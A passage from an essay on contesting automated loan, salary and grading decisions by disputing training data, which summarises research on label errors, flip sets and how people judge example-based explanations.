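| A label is wrong, but the decision survives the corrections | Correct the data and let the decision stand |
| The labels are right, but there is a specific reason why the pattern does not fit this case | Have a person decide the case afresh |
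| The labels are right and no such reason exists | Let the decision stand, unless there are other grounds for complaint |

Reversal is reasonable in the first row because the lender chose to rely on its model, and the corrected model would have approved the loan. A fresh decision is better for the film review, because a person can read it and see that it is favourable without anyone deleting a correct training instance. For a loan, an employee making a fresh decision would need information the model lacked, or a good reason to weigh the existing information differently.

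Changing the training data also changes other people's results. If the lender corrects borrower 2's label and refits its line, the savings an applicant needs for a loan fall from about 2.7 to 1.5, and everyone it refused with savings in that range would now qualify. The error harmed those applicants too, and the lender should reconsider their cases, so the effect on them is hardly an objection to correcting a false record. But effects on other people are a strong objection to deleting a true record for one person's benefit, because the deletion would alter decisions about people for whom the record was good evidence. If places are limited, as in university admissions, someone else might lose one.

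The lender could avoid this by changing the disputed decision but not the model. Applicants in the same position would then get different decisions depending on whether they complained. That is tolerable if the complaint is based on something specific to one person, such as Yaojun's illness, but not if it is based on a wrong label that affected all of those applicants.

People can also object to a decision because of errors that nobody has located. Meyer and colleagues imagine a company that uses its current salaries to set pay for new employees. Some of the women may be underpaid by up to $10,000 because of discrimination, but no one can tell which ones. The company's model sets a new employee's salary at $73,000, while models trained on plausibly corrected versions of the data would give figures from $68,000 to $83,000. She cannot point to a false record, but she can fairly say that her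 exact salary depends partly on which flawed dataset the company happened to have.

Besides passing such cases to a person, Meyer and colleagues consider having the model abstain or giving everyone the most favourable result in their range. They recognise that the last option is probably impossible when resources are scarce. They also suspect that some random choice between models might help, so that a person doesn't get the same arbitrary result from one organisation after another. This would spread the bad luck among more people, but it wouldn't give any applicant a better justification for the decision.

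Doubtful labels may affect some groups more than others. Meyer and colleagues predicted incomes in five US states and asked whose predictions could change if some labels were wrong. In every state but Wisconsin, men's predictions were more robust than women's, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The results also depended on whether the researchers assumed the data understated one group's income or overstated the other's. An organisation that waits for complaints could miss such a pattern, because applicants see only their own results.

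### What people make of training examples

The argument also assumes that people can use training examples to assess a decision. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues studied reactions to several kinds of explanation in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), including one that cited a similar past case. They interviewed 19 people in a lab and ran online experiments with 325 and 65 others. In one fictional case, an insurer denied Sarah its cheapest premium and explained the decision by telling her about Claire, a previous customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year.

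Several interviewees objected to this kind of reasoning. One said that Joel's poor performance did not mean Jing would perform badly, since other things could have influenced his. Another pointed out that nobody knew why John had failed to repay his loan, and that he might have become terminally ill. In that case John's label would be correct, but his default would be weak evidence about whether anyone else would repay. Others wanted to know how many past customers the computer had considered.

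The online results were less clear. Among the 325 people who each saw one style of explanation, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of style on how just the decisions seemed. Style mattered mainly to the 65 people who compared several explanations of the same case. Participants were also told only that Claire was a similar customer. They might have been more troubled to learn that removing one person's record would have changed the outcome.

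*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten users and developers of machine learning in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. None knew of explanations that trace a prediction to training examples. A doctor was curious about the training data but had no time to examine it, and one developer doubted that a single example in a large dataset would be informative.

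*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports the same interviews and adds a survey of 31 model developers. The developers investigated a wrong prediction about a bird and another about a person's credit, and could ask to see between one and ten relevant training examples. Nobody asked for just one, and about 64% of the choices were for the maximum of ten, so some developers might have wanted more. Some also worried that changing the data to fix one error would alter the model's behaviour elsewhere.

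These developers wanted to repair a model, while a refused applicant wants a different decision, so they may prefer different evidence. The result still poses a problem for the argument. A flip set of one example is the easiest to dispute and makes for the most striking complaint, but none of the developers chose that kind of evidence. A reviewer who also saw similar cases with other outcomes could better judge whether the one example was unusual.

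Most applicants would need help with this. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field and earlier disputes. The case worker could also read a flip set and recognise which objections were worth pursuing. Huang and Grote admit that their proposal would be expensive and could expose private information or business secrets.

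### Whether to use a model that needs such appeals

Yang, Jain and Wallace raise a more basic objection to their own proposal, which is that if a decision is so sensitive that people need a way to dispute the training data, it may be better not to use a model at all. They sympathise with this view and doubt that automated essay grading is appropriate in the setting they describe. But they think appropriateness is a matter of degree and that a means of challenge could be useful even when less is at stake. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly question whether an organisation should automate a decision if it cannot give people what they need to contest it.

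Huang and Grote discuss critics of a right to explanation, who reply that this holds algorithms to a higher standard than human institutions. A loan officer also learns from past borrowers and could not list the ones who shaped her opinion of a new applicant. Banning the model would leave that influence in place and make it harder to examine.

The case against using a model is strongest where a competent person can judge the matter directly. A teacher can reread the cyclist essay and defend a grade by pointing to what the student wrote, which is a better answer to the student than any argument about the memoir essay. The case is weaker for loans and bail, where the file does not contain the answer and people may decide worse than the algorithm, as most of the bail judges did.
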